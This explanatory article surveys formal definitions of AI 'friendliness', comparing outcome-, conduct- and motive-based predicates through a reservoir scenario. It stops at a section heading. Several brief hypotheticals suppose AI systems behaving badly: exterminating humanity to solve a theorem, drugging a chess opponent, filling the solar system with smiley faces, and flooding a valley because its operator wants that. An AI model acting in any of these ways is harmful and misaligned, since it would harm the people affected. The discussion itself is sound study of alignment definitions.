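# Formal definitions of friendliness for agents across all situations

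## What is meant by a friendly agent

In artificial intelligence research, a friendly agent is a system that makes its own decisions and acts to benefit people and not to harm them. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" for advanced machines of this kind and discussed it at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). According to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion took place, researchers dropped the term from around 2015 in favour of "AI alignment", whose meaning is also disputed.

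There is no standard formal account of what must be true of an agent for it to count as friendly. The ideas needed for one are spread across the Friendly AI literature, game theory, logics of ability and responsibility, causal accounts of harm, and the theory of computation.

### The basic concepts

An agent is, roughly, anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) conceded in their survey, *Intelligent Agents*, that no single definition was generally accepted. They described a weak notion, in which an agent works without direct intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes and takes the initiative. Their stronger notion adds mental states such as belief and intention.

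A thinner notion is enough for defining friendliness. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe an agent by what it does and leave open whether it thinks at all. At each moment t the agent receives a percept oₜ and performs an action aₜ. In slightly simplified notation, its agent function f picks the action from everything perceived so far:

aₜ = f(o₀, o₁, …, oₜ)

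Such a rule is also called a *policy*. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 20 follows a very simple one.

The environment has a state xₜ at each moment. One function gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, xₜ₊₁ = fₑ(aₜ, xₜ). Another gives the agent's percept from the current state, oₜ = fₚ(xₜ), and the percept may contain only a small part of the information in that state. The agent function, the environment and its initial state together determine the whole history of states. This version is deterministic; Russell and Subramanian say that chance can be included, but that this makes the presentation more complicated.

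A *situation* is the state of the world in which the agent must act, together with what the agent has observed. For a driver at a junction, it includes a lorry hidden from view behind a hedge. An *outcome* is the whole course of events that follows from a situation, given the agent's policy and everything else that acts. In one outcome, the driver pulls out, the lorry brakes, and both drivers get home.

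The remaining concepts come from logic. A *predicate* is a statement with blanks that becomes true or false once someone fills them in. For example, "___ is open on ___" is true of the bakery and Saturday but false of the bakery and Sunday. A statement with the quantifier "for every" is about all members of a collection, so "every seat on this bus is taken" is false if even one seat is free. A statement with the quantifier "there exists" is true if it holds for at least one member, so "some key on this ring opens the door" is true if a single key works. When a statement uses both quantifiers, their order matters. "For every door, there exists a key that opens it" is true in most buildings, but "there exists a key that opens every door" is true only in buildings with a master key.

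### Where the term comes from

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky applied the term "Friendly AI" to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He meant outward conduct and did not assume that the machine would have anything like the human instinct for friendship.

He also admitted that the phrase leaves friendly behaviour largely undefined. Twenty futurists would describe it in twenty different ways, since each imagines a different AI in a different future. A machine like Skynet in the *Terminator* films is plainly unfriendly. Killing a human would usually be unfriendly too, but he asked whether it is unfriendly for a doctor to give a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's explicit and informed request.

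To reduce the disagreement, Yudkowsky let the right conduct vary with the situation. A perfectly friendly AI does whatever is friendly in its role, whether it controls a city's traffic or all the matter in a solar system. The right conduct also depends on the facts. He imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller sends cars to whichever side actually produces fewer accidents. Nobody could write out all these conditionals in advance, so he required that a friendly AI be designed to work without explicit instructions for every possible situation.

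Yudkowsky proposed a minimal test for any account of friendliness, which he called "definitional feasibility". The account must settle at least the cases on which human intuitions already agree. His example was an AI that exterminates humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. He guessed, without survey data, that probably at least 95 per cent of people would call that unfriendly. The test is sensible, because an account that approves of the extermination is not an account of friendliness, though one that leaves the hard cases open may still be useful.

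The 2001 work separated the *content* of friendliness (which decisions are right) from two engineering problems, building an AI that can learn this content and building one that wants to learn it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky made the distinction sharper by listing three tasks: keeping a well-specified goal fixed in a system that rewrites itself, choosing something nice for the system to do, and designing a framework for that goal that does not wipe out the human species. Only the second task concerns what friendliness is, and his proposal for it was, roughly, to do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. He considered the framework the hard task. For example, an AI with the goal of making humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

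He therefore warned against spending much effort on definitions. He called arguing about the content of friendliness "easy, fun, and distracting" and compared it to planning the victory party before the revolution. This is a fair complaint about debates over the ideal future, but it has less force against attempts to state a minimum requirement, because anyone who claims to have built the safe framework needs a criterion that could show the claim to be false.

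### Benevolence in multi-agent systems

"Benevolent" already had a technical meaning in research on multi-agent systems when Yudkowsky put it in his subtitle. This field, called distributed AI in the 1980s, studies several programs that act in the same environment. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed that virtually everyone in the field assumed the agents' goals were identical or at least free of conflict. Such agents trade data and carry out whatever tasks the others request. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and set out to remove it. An automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another secretary has to represent its own owner's wishes, and military vehicles from two allied battalions may meet while on different missions. Rosenschein and Genesereth instead gave each agent its own payoffs, as game theory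 does, and let the agents make binding deals.

Ten years later, Wooldridge and Jennings stated the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and that every agent will therefore always try to do what others ask of it. But an agent can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. In *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, Mohamed and Huhns found that some researchers call an agent benevolent if it accepts all requests for help, and others if it shares the goals of its fellow agents. They also report an objection from Durfee and colleagues that agents with shared goals are really selfish, since each acts only to achieve its own interpretation of those goals.

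Mohamed and Huhns proposed a definition closer to everyday usage. A benevolent agent helps without being told to, intends to benefit its society, and expects no immediate reward. It does so while pursuing a goal of its own, which the help neither advances nor prevents. In their example, a driver who stops to drag a mattress off the road loses time but helps everyone behind. If the same driver were carrying a heart-attack patient, they could steer around the mattress and still count as benevolent.

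None of these notions amounts to friendliness towards people. Two autonomous weapons with the same target have no conflicting goals and may help each other perfectly, whatever they do to the people at the target. An agent that accepts all requests also accepts harmful ones. Wooldridge and Jennings quote Yoav Shoham's remark that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent, which transmits current whenever it believes that we want current. If benevolence were only compliance, the light switch would be fully benevolent. Lillis (2012) notes in *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* that modern definitions of an agent tend to leave benevolence out.

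*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measures whether agents that run on large language models help one another unasked. Each agent had its own task and a limited number of turns, and could also do favours for another agent. With the default budget of 15 turns, the favour rate was 86 per cent. It fell to 43 per cent with 8 turns and to zero with 4, although the agents still succeeded at 98 per cent of their own tasks with 4 turns. When the agents were explicitly instructed to help where possible, the rate at 4 turns rose to 87 per cent, so the short budget had not made helping impossible. Whether an observer would have called these agents benevolent depends on whether the observer saw only the 15-turn runs or only the uninstructed 4-turn runs, which is why good conduct in one situation is weak evidence of good conduct in another.

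### The 2012 dispute over "Friendly AI"

By 2012 "Friendly AI" had competing meanings. *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a post on the LessWrong forum, took its title from a common practice there, in which participants ban a contested word and have to say what they mean without it. The post responded to a remark by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". It objected that surely nobody thinks this of the definition on the institute's own website, which described a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

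The post listed other definitions. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere of an AI "created with specified motivations". Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined friendly systems as ones "designed to be of low risk". Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon required a stable and desirable utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes that the AI tries to maximise). Another candidate was an AI whose motives express an ideal extrapolation of human values.

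An agent can easily satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. A programmer can specify terrible motivations. A machine may be low-risk only because its makers have isolated it from the world. As the post notes, an AI with a flawed extrapolation of human values could still do good overall.

Shifting between senses of "friendly" can make an unsupported conclusion look justified, and the post found an example. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had discussed "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions, and had reasoned that whoever could design a friendly oracle could most likely also design a friendly AI without that restriction. This does not follow if "friendly" means low in risk, because the restriction may be what makes the oracle safe, but it is plausible if "friendly" means having a safe utility function. One of the three replied that they had meant the utility function. He had written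 "low risk" because he thought survival was the real challenge and anything nicer would be easy to add afterwards.

Muehlhauser also replied. He wrote that Friendly AI would be incoherent in the sense he had intended if the only way to get a beneficial superintelligence required something like extrapolating human values, and nobody ever managed to make sense of that idea. He thereby concedes the post's main point, because he attributes the incoherence to one route to a beneficial AI rather than to the phrase "beneficial to humanity".

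Commenters also debated whether Friendly AI can be defined before it is built. One participant compared it to quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. Fully knowing what "quicksort" means requires knowing how to do it, the participant argued, so anyone who knew in enough detail what "Friendly AI" means would already have the program. Others answered that "Friendly AI" corresponds to the desired result of sorting, a list in the right order, which people can describe without knowing any method. The second view is better, because engineers write specifications for things that nobody has built yet, and sometimes for things that nobody can build.

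A more radical doubt is that there may be nothing to specify. *Godseed* (2014), an essay on benevolent-looking goals for AI, argues that benevolence is hard to tell apart from malevolence because neither has a Platonic form. Always preferring humans to machines, for example, may be a form of speciesism. But a definition can be worth stating without a Platonic form if people agree on enough clear cases, and an agent that exterminates humanity to prove a theorem is clearly unfriendly.

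### Why a formal definition is wanted

Russell and Subramanian explain the general reason using an unspecified property P. If researchers define P, they can hope to design a system that provably has it, but the effort is worthwhile only if P is something people actually care about. The usual claims about friendliness also depend on P. Friendliness is possible if some agent has P and impossible if every agent lacks it, and a particular agent is provably friendly if there is a proof that it has P. None of these claims is true or false until someone specifies P. The claim that friendliness is possible is modest if P means "beneficial on the whole", but it may not even make sense if P means "expresses an ideal extrapolation of human values", as Muehlhauser feared.

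A precise definition may turn out to be impossible to satisfy. Perfect rationality, which Russell and Subramanian discuss, is an example. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant. Computing which action that is takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. The definition was still useful because it let people see that the standard was unattainable and look for a weaker one. Russell and Subramanian proposed that an agent do as well as its computational resources allow. A precise definition of friendliness may also be impossible to satisfy, which is a reason to begin with a minimum standard.

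Their ideas and Yudkowsky's combine naturally into a two-step formal definition of friendliness, though neither they nor Yudkowsky wrote one down. The first step defines a predicate that takes an agent and a situation and is true when the agent is friendly in that situation. The second step quantifies over situations, so that an agent is friendly without qualification if the predicate is true of it in every situation.

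## Writing friendliness as a predicate on an agent and a situation

The predicate F(π, s) is true when agent π is friendly in situation s. Applying it requires deciding what the agent is, what a situation includes, how far ahead to look and whose welfare matters. The same conduct can count as friendly or unfriendly depending on these choices.

### A reservoir above three million people

An agent runs a reservoir above a valley where 3 million people live. Mass harm here means at least 1 million deaths. The agent may face any of five situations.

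| Situation | Option and result | Option and result |
|---|---|---|
| Q, the quiet season | Repair the dam: the danger ends | Delay the repair: the agent later faces B |
| B, the breach | Open the gates: 2 million die | Keep them shut: 3 million die |
| W, a leak that others caused | Sound the alarm: everyone survives | Stay silent: 2 million die |
| L1 | Open the gates: nobody dies | Shut them: 2 million die |
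| L2 | Open the gates: 2 million die | Shut them: nobody dies |

The agent can't tell L1 from L2 because its gauges show the same readings in both, so a fixed rule that opens the gates in one also opens them in the other.

Three policies are enough for most comparisons. *Careful* repairs the dam in Q, opens the gates in B and sounds the alarm in W. *Delayer* acts like Careful except in Q, where it puts off the repair. *Bystander* acts like Careful except in W, where it stays silent.

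### A definition in prose

In *Towards Friendly AI*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) review the literature on friendliness and announce a formal definition. They define friendly AI as an initiative to create systems that put human safety and well-being first and "actively foster mutual respect, understanding, and trust between humans and AI". The systems must also fit human values and emotional needs "in all interactions and decisions".

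This is a sentence of English, with no variables and no formula. The closing words do the work of a universal quantifier, but there is no predicate for them to quantify over. Taken literally, the definition is also about an initiative, so a research project could satisfy it while the resulting machine did not. A charitable reconstruction would apply it to the machine and split it into parts:

F(π, s) ⇔ Safety(π, s) and Respect(π, s) and Trust(π, s) and Values(π, s)

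The definition gives no test for any of its four parts. In B, opening the gates presumably puts safety first, since it kills fewer people, but the definition doesn't settle whether an agent that drowns 2 million people has fitted their values and emotional needs. Whether an agent meets the requirement of mutual trust also depends partly on the people. If the valley's residents distrust all machines, an agent that sounds the alarm in W and saves everyone still fails. That result might be acceptable in a standard for companion robots, but it is strange in one for a dam controller.

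Sun and colleagues considered a simpler definition, which they attribute to Mittelstadt, that friendly AI will benefit humanity or at least not harm it. They thought this was closer to safe AI than to friendly AI. Their objection fits the ordinary use of the word, since people don't call a neighbour friendly merely for doing no harm. The simpler definition is still a better starting point for a formal one, because harms such as deaths can be counted.

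### What the agent is

The argument π can stand for a policy, for the program that produces the policy, or for the motives behind it.

Russell and Subramanian separate the policy, which they call the agent function, from the agent program that produces it. The program runs step by step on a particular machine and may produce no action while it is still computing. Every program gives rise to an agent function, but for many agent functions, no program on that machine can compute the actions in time. In their example of tournament chess, a program could in principle search until it finds the best move, but it would lose on time, so its agent function is not that of the ideal player.

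At the reservoir, a program might also need two hours to conclude that it should sound the alarm in W, when the water takes one hour to reach the valley. Its policy in W amounts to silence, so a predicate on policies treats it as silent. This seems right, since the people in the valley get no warning before the water arrives. A predicate on programs could be more lenient, or could distinguish two programs that always act alike, such as one that looks its actions up in a table and one that plans them. To apply a predicate on motives, we have to examine more than the agent's actions, or else infer its motives from them.

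Some agents also act at random. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities over actions. If such an agent sounds the alarm in W with 99 per cent probability, the situation and the policy no longer determine whether 2 million people die.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) contains a precise way to handle this. It starts from a decision process M, in which each state offers the agent several actions and each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. Fixing the policy removes the choices and leaves a Markov chain, which moves from state to state by chance alone. A formula φ in a probabilistic logic is then either true or false at a given state of that chain. It might state, for example, that the probability of ever reaching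 mass harm is below one in a million. The paper calls a policy feasible if φ holds at the initial state. Replacing the initial state with an arbitrary one gives a predicate of the required kind:

F(π, s) ⇔ φ is true at s in the chain that M and π produce

The logic provides only the form of the definition, so someone still has to choose φ and, with it, the level of risk a friendly agent may impose.

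### What the situation includes

The simplest choice is to let s be a state of the world, including facts hidden from the agent. L1 and L2 are then two situations, and a policy can pass in one and fail in the other even though it does the same thing in both.

Alternatively, s could be a history. Delayer reaches B through its own neglect, while another agent might take over the controls from a negligent predecessor an hour before the breach. The dam, the water and the valley are the same in both cases, so if s is only the present state, F must give both agents the same verdict for opening the gates. F can treat them differently if s is a history. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) uses the standard term "Markovian" for a policy whose next action depends only on the last state visited. F can take into account how an agent reached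 B even if the agent's policy is Markovian.

The third option is an information state, the set of all states the agent cannot tell apart. L1 and L2 become a single situation with two possible results. This is fairer to the agent, but defining F then requires a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst case or a probability-weighted average.

If s includes both the state and the observations, as it did for the driver at the junction, F can depend on either or both. The agent can only act on what it has observed, whereas the number of deaths depends on the actual state.

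The situation should also include how powerful the agent is. A reply to *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example. A weak robot that wants to beat someone at chess looks for good moves, while a stronger robot with the same aim may work out how to drug its opponent's tea. A verdict about the weak robot therefore does not carry over to the stronger one.

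### How far ahead, and for whom

If F covers only the next step, delaying the repair in Q counts as harmless, but over a longer period the delay leads to the breach. Russell and Subramanian avoid choosing a cut-off by defining their utility function on whole histories of states. In their account, the function expresses what the designer cares about, and the agent may contain no representation of it.

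Other formalisms do include a cut-off. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) formalises an old moral principle about actions with both good and bad effects. One of its conditions is that the action do more good than harm up to a horizon H:

∑ from y = t+1 to H of [ ∑ μ(f, y) over facts f that the action starts − ∑ μ(f, y) over facts f that it ends ] > γ

Here t is the time of the action, μ(f, y) is the value of fact f at time y, and γ is a positive number that the designer picks. If the breach would come in ten years and H is five years away, delaying the repair in Q counts as good on balance, because the sum includes the money saved but not the deaths.

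The definition must also name a protected group P, so that mass harm means at least 1 million deaths in P. For the reservoir, P might contain the valley's residents, all living humans, or future people as well. If P contains only the company that owns the dam, staying silent in W may count as friendly. Sun and colleagues mention proposals to extend friendliness to animals. The same threshold would then cover far more events, since an ordinary flood that drowns no people can kill a million animals.

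### Judging by what happens

An outcome-based predicate depends on the events that follow from s when the agent uses π. The simplest version is true if and only if those events include no mass harm. It is easy to apply, but no policy can satisfy it in B, so it is false both for Careful and for an agent that lets all 3 million people die.

One remedy is to compare the outcome with the alternatives. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) turn three moral principles into formal tests of a robot's plan. They assign a number to each fact and action, negative for bad ones. Their utilitarian test allows a plan only if its final state is at least as good as every other state the robot could have reached.

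They illustrate it with the trolley problem, in which a train is heading for five people and the robot can pull a lever to divert it towards one. Each death counts −1 and each survival +1. If the robot refrains, the resulting state is worth −5 + 1 = −4, and if it pulls the lever, the state is worth 5 − 1 = 4. The test therefore forbids refraining, and it would also require opening the gates in B.

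The utilitarian test is a very demanding account of friendliness. An agent that could save 3 million people fails the test if it saves all but one of them, just as it would if it saved nobody.

Outcome-based predicates also make friendliness depend partly on luck, as L1 and L2 illustrate. It seems odd to call an agent friendly on Monday and unfriendly on Tuesday if its readings, reasoning and action were the same on both days. But the people in the valley have good reason to care more about the outcome than about the quality of the reasoning, and a predicate that excludes luck must also exclude some of the deaths.

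### Judging by the action chosen

A conduct-based predicate depends on what the agent does. Krarup and colleagues formalise a strict version, in which a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad in itself. Their third test, "do no harm", combines conduct with outcome. It forbids a plan if some bad fact is true at the end and one of the plan's actions had that fact as an effect. The three tests do not all give the same verdict on the trolley problem.

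| Test | Pull the lever | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: reach the best available state | permitted | forbidden |
| Strict conduct: perform no bad action | permitted | permitted |
| Do no harm: cause no bad result | forbidden | permitted |

The strict test permits both plans only because Krarup and colleagues gave pulling and refraining a value of zero. If they had given pulling the lever a negative value, the verdict would flip. The reservoir example shows why fixed labels are a poor basis for friendliness. If "open the gates" is labeled "bad", the test forbids opening them in B, where doing so spares a million lives, and if it is labeled "neutral", the test permits opening them in L2, where doing so kills 2 million people for nothing. A conduct-based predicate therefore has to judge the action together with the situation.

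A more flexible account does this by appealing to friendship. On this account one is friendly if one behaves as a proper friend would in a similar situation. As a formula, which is again a reconstruction, it might read:

F(π, s) ⇔ the action π takes in s is one that a proper friend might take in s

Sun and colleagues discuss a version of friendliness for machines under the name "as-if friendship". It does not require the machine to have feelings or to be anyone's friend. The staff of a good café are friendly to their customers without being friends with them.

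The account's defenders concede that the simple formula needs adjusting. A real friend may have to confront someone about their drinking or make a serious sacrifice for them, but nobody expects this of a person who is merely friendly. Machines also do jobs that no friend does, such as sorting through millions of business transactions. The revised account therefore requires only that the machine imitate enough aspects of friendship, including honesty, empathy and wishing the other person well. It also allows some harm. If a drunk person tries to drive off, a friendly machine would intervene even if doing so caused a minor injury.

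This describes a good companion rather well, but it has two gaps as a definition of F. The word "enough" implies a threshold that nobody has set. More seriously, friendship is partial. A friend of one family in the valley might warn that family first, or open whichever gate floods somebody else's street. Friendship is a relation between an agent and a particular person, so the predicate needs a third argument. Even then, being a friend to each of 3 million people gives the agent no established way to choose which 2 million will drown in B.

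### Judging by what the agent is trying to do

Motive-based predicates depend on what the agent is trying to do, rather than on its actions or their results. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known definition of this kind in 2018, under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if A is trying to do what H wants it to do. He compared A to a human assistant who does their best for an employer.

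The phrase "what H wants" has two readings, and Christiano chose the one philosophers call *de dicto*. Suppose A goes to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, "what H wants" means the oranges, which A is not trying to get. On the *de dicto* reading, A is trying to satisfy H's wishes, whatever they are, but is mistaken about their content, so Christiano counts A as aligned. An aligned system also tries to find out what H wants, which includes judging when a question is worth bothering H with.

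Alignment in this sense depends on motive, not on knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant can misunderstand instructions, overlook side effects, or even build an unaligned AI by accident. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. At the reservoir, an agent that opens the gates in L2 because its gauges can't distinguish L2 from L1 may be fully aligned, even though 2 million people die.

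Supporters of this separation argue that it isolates the urgent part of the problem, because a system that is really trying to help will make mistakes but seems much less likely to wipe out humanity. Critics reply that some urgent problems are about competence, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AI systems, where good intentions are little use without skill. This objection matters more for a predicate that has to hold in every situation, because it also covers situations where a well-meaning agent lacks the necessary skill.

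The post on inner alignment terminology calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. It calls an agent "intent aligned" if the best possible policy for the objective it appears to pursue would be impact aligned. An intent aligned agent that also performs well on that objective in unfamiliar conditions is supposed to be impact aligned. One reader objected that "well" is undefined, and gave the example of an AI researcher who means no harm, is good at the job and unknowingly builds a dangerous system. It is unclear whether this researcher fails the condition of intent alignment or that of performing well.

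A second difficulty is that Christiano's definition concerns one operator. If H wants to flood the valley, an aligned agent floods it. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore separates "aimability", getting a system to do what its owner intends, for good or ill, from "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. Christiano's definition covers aimability. To turn it into a definition of friendliness, one would have to replace H with the whole protected group, whose members want different things.

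Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. We cannot infer what a machine is trying to do from what its training selected for, since evolution selected humans for reproductive success and few humans try to maximise it. Two lines of research have attempted a more exact definition.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) identifies an intention with a set of states, I, that an agent acts to reach. It assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and acts optimally. A policy π shows evidence of intending I in state s if no available policy has a better chance of reaching I from s. For I to be an intention of π outright, the equation must hold in every state:

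for every s: probability that π reaches I from s = highest probability with which any policy reaches I from s

This has the same two-step form as the definition of friendliness, but it doesn't distinguish between policies in B when I is the set of states in which the danger has passed without mass harm. No policy can reach such a state from B, so the highest probability of reaching one is zero, and every policy attains it. An agent that keeps the gates shut and lets all 3 million people die therefore shows as much evidence of trying to avoid mass harm as one that opens them.

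*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention by what would change an agent's preference between actions. In the simplest version, an agent intends outcome o with action a if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to bring about o. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. If the money were guaranteed anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn it down if the car's destruction were guaranteed instead, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

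The test gives a sensible answer for B. Careful intends the remaining million to survive. It does not intend the 2 million deaths, because keeping the gates shut would become no more attractive if that were certain to cause those deaths too.

The reasoning about Alice's car gives a more worrying result in Q. Suppose Delayer puts off the repair to save money and knows about the coming breach. The deaths are then an unintended side effect, so Delayer would satisfy a predicate that forbade only intended mass harm. Ward and colleagues say they are capturing *direct* intent, which they contrast with *indirect* intent, a wider legal notion that includes almost certain side effects. A motive-based account of friendliness would need at least the wider notion, and even that would not cover an agent that never thought about the valley.

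Some formal work combines all three families. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) states the doctrine of double effect for an agent, an action, a situation and a time, so its arguments are almost those of F. The action must not be forbidden, which concerns conduct. It must do enough net good, which concerns outcomes, and the agent must intend only the good effects. The 2017 formalisation also requires that the harmful effects not be the means to the good ones, and the 2021 paper requires that the agent would rather not have had to act at all. Combining the families does not remove their individual problems. Opening the gates in B starts a flood and ends the pressure on the dam, so whether it does net good depends on the value the designer assigned to ending the pressure.

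### A scale from adversarial to friendly

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, give the most mathematical account of friendliness in this literature. They treat it as a matter of degree. A player chooses an action X, its environment chooses an action Z, and the player receives a payoff U(X, Z). The question is whether the environment is a friend or a foe. Both sides have a default strategy, Q, and may move away from it to another strategy, P. The objective function is:

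J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) · D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) · D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The first term is the player's expected payoff. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The second and third terms therefore penalize moving away from the defaults. The number α controls how freely the player can move away from its default, and β does the same for the environment.

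The sign of β fixes the environment's attitude. If β is positive, the environment picks its strategy to make J as large as possible, which helps the player. If β is negative, it makes J as small as possible. The size of β determines how strongly it reacts. Near zero it barely leaves its default, and at zero it is indifferent. For a given strategy of the player, the environment's best response is:

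P(z) = Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)) / N

Here U(z) is the player's expected payoff if the environment chooses z, and N makes the probabilities add up to one.

Ortega and Legg tried this on slot machines with two arms. In each round, the machine secretly puts a reward behind one arm and the player pulls an arm. By default, every machine has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the first arm and a 60 per cent chance of choosing the second. Putting each machine's β into the formula gives the player's chance of winning with a predictable strategy.

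| Type of machine | β | Always pull arm 1 | Always pull arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 64% | 80% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| Adversarial | −1 | 20% | 36% |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 8% | 17% |

If the player instead flips a fair coin in each round, both placements have the same expected payoff, the exponential factors cancel, and all four machines stick to their defaults. The player then wins half the time against both friend and foe. A test of friendliness can therefore fail to tell them apart because it gives the machine nothing to react to. The machine's attitude also affects how one should play, since it is better to be predictable with a friend and to randomise against an enemy.

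To apply this to friendly AI, we have to treat people as the player and the AI as the environment. The mathematics permits this because, as Ortega and Legg point out, the analysis is symmetrical. Abel and colleagues make a similar observation about their definitions, in which swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment. The candidate predicate is then that β is greater than zero. It resembles Christiano's definition in separating attitude from ability, since the sign of β represents whether the AI is for or against people and its size represents how much the AI can help or harm them.

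It also shares that definition's weakness, because it defines friendliness as a shift away from a default, and the default may be very bad. Suppose an AI in Q repairs the dam 1 per cent of the time by default, and that repairing is worth 1 to the valley and delaying is worth 0. With β = 1, the formula raises the chance of repair to 2.7 per cent. This AI has the same positive β as the friendly slot machine, but the dam still breaches more than 97 times in 100.

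The payoff U also has to represent all 3 million people at once, although their interests differ whenever opening a gate saves some of them and drowns others. The model covers only a single-round game. Ortega and Legg leave sequences of moves to future work, but the outcome at the reservoir depends on the sequence. Delay in Q kills nobody until a later move, so the model accounts for the danger only if someone has already worked out the consequences and written them into U.

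## The minimal criterion of avoiding mass harm when possible

People disagree about what attitude a friendly agent should have and about how to weigh the interests of 3 million residents against one another. Far fewer would dispute that an agent is unfriendly if it lets a million of them die when it could have prevented this. The minimal criterion turns that judgement into a formula:

F(π, s) ⇔ (Avoidable(s) ⇒ no outcome of following π from s is in H)

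Under this formula, agent π is friendly in situation s if and only if either mass harm is unavoidable in s or no possible outcome of π's conduct in s contains mass harm. H is the set of outcomes that contain mass harm, which in the reservoir case means at least 1 million deaths. The formula is a reconstruction, but similar versions of each of its parts appear in the literature.

The phrase "no outcome" is strict. If chance or other people affect the result, the same policy can lead to several outcomes, and the agent fails if any of them involves mass harm.

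### Why the criterion has a condition

Without Avoidable(s), the formula would require that no outcome be in H. That is the simplest outcome-based predicate, which no policy can satisfy in B, so no agent could be friendly in every situation if B were one of them. Philosophers often express this objection as "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do.

The arrow ⇒ means "if … then" as logicians use it, so the whole statement is false only when the condition is true and the consequence is false. Three cases can arise.

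| Is mass harm avoidable in s? | Can π's conduct end in mass harm? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | π passes |
| Yes | Yes | π fails |
| No | Yes | π passes vacuously |

If π avoids mass harm, then mass harm must be avoidable. On a day without danger, mass harm counts as avoidable because anything the agent does avoids it. Whether it is avoidable in cases like L1, where the agent could save everyone by opening the gates but cannot know this, depends on the exact definition of "avoidable".

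An agent that passes only because the condition is false satisfies the criterion *vacuously*. Similarly, a teacher who promises to mark every essay by Friday keeps the promise if nobody hands one in. We can't infer anything about an agent's goodwill from a vacuous pass, just as we can't judge the teacher's diligence from that kept promise. Weak agents can easily pass this way. A garden sprinkler in the valley passes in W because it can neither stop a flood nor warn anyone, but Bystander, which has an alarm, does not.

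Yudkowsky remarked in 2022 that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge. His point was that a sponge doesn't stop others from building a dangerous machine. A sponge also satisfies the minimal criterion in every situation, because it can behave in only one way and so avoids mass harm whenever it can.

Few people would call a sponge friendly, as this definition does. Anyone who rejects this result can replace the first ⇔ with ⇒. Passing the test is then necessary for friendliness but may not be sufficient. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is still enough to reject agents that fail the test.

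### The verdicts at the reservoir

An outcome is the whole course of events after s, so the criterion covers everything that follows from the agent's conduct, not just its next action. This matters most in Q, where Delayer puts off the repair and later faces the breach, then opens the gates, and 2 million people die. Delayer could have prevented the deaths by repairing the dam, so it fails in Q. Careful and Bystander repair the dam and pass.

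If the criterion covered only the next action, Delayer would pass in Q and pass vacuously in B, even though 2 million people would die.

Video games contain harmless versions of the same problem. *Trial without Error* (2017) studies how to train game-playing programs without any catastrophes, using a human supervisor who can block bad actions. Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the paper stipulates what counts. In Pong, it is a catastrophe if the paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen. The supervisor can prevent this at the last moment by moving the paddle up, even without being good at the game. Losing a point often can't be prevented at the last moment, because the critical error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Delayer's error in Q is of this kind, so a test that began at the breach would miss it.

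In W, Careful and Delayer sound the alarm and pass. Bystander stays silent and fails, even though others caused the leak, because the formula treats harm an agent allows the same as harm it causes.

All three policies open the gates in B, so we learn little from comparing them there. It helps to add a fourth, *Hoarder*, which acts like Careful but keeps the gates shut in B to save water.

| Policy | Q | B | W |
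|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | passes | passes vacuously | passes |
| Delayer | fails | passes vacuously | passes |
| Bystander | passes | passes vacuously | fails |
| Hoarder | passes | passes vacuously | passes |

The criterion sorts the three original policies as most people would. But it gives Hoarder the same verdicts as Careful, although Hoarder's choice in B leads to a million more deaths. Both 2 million and 3 million deaths count as mass harm, and the formula cannot rank one above the other.

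### When mass harm is unavoidable

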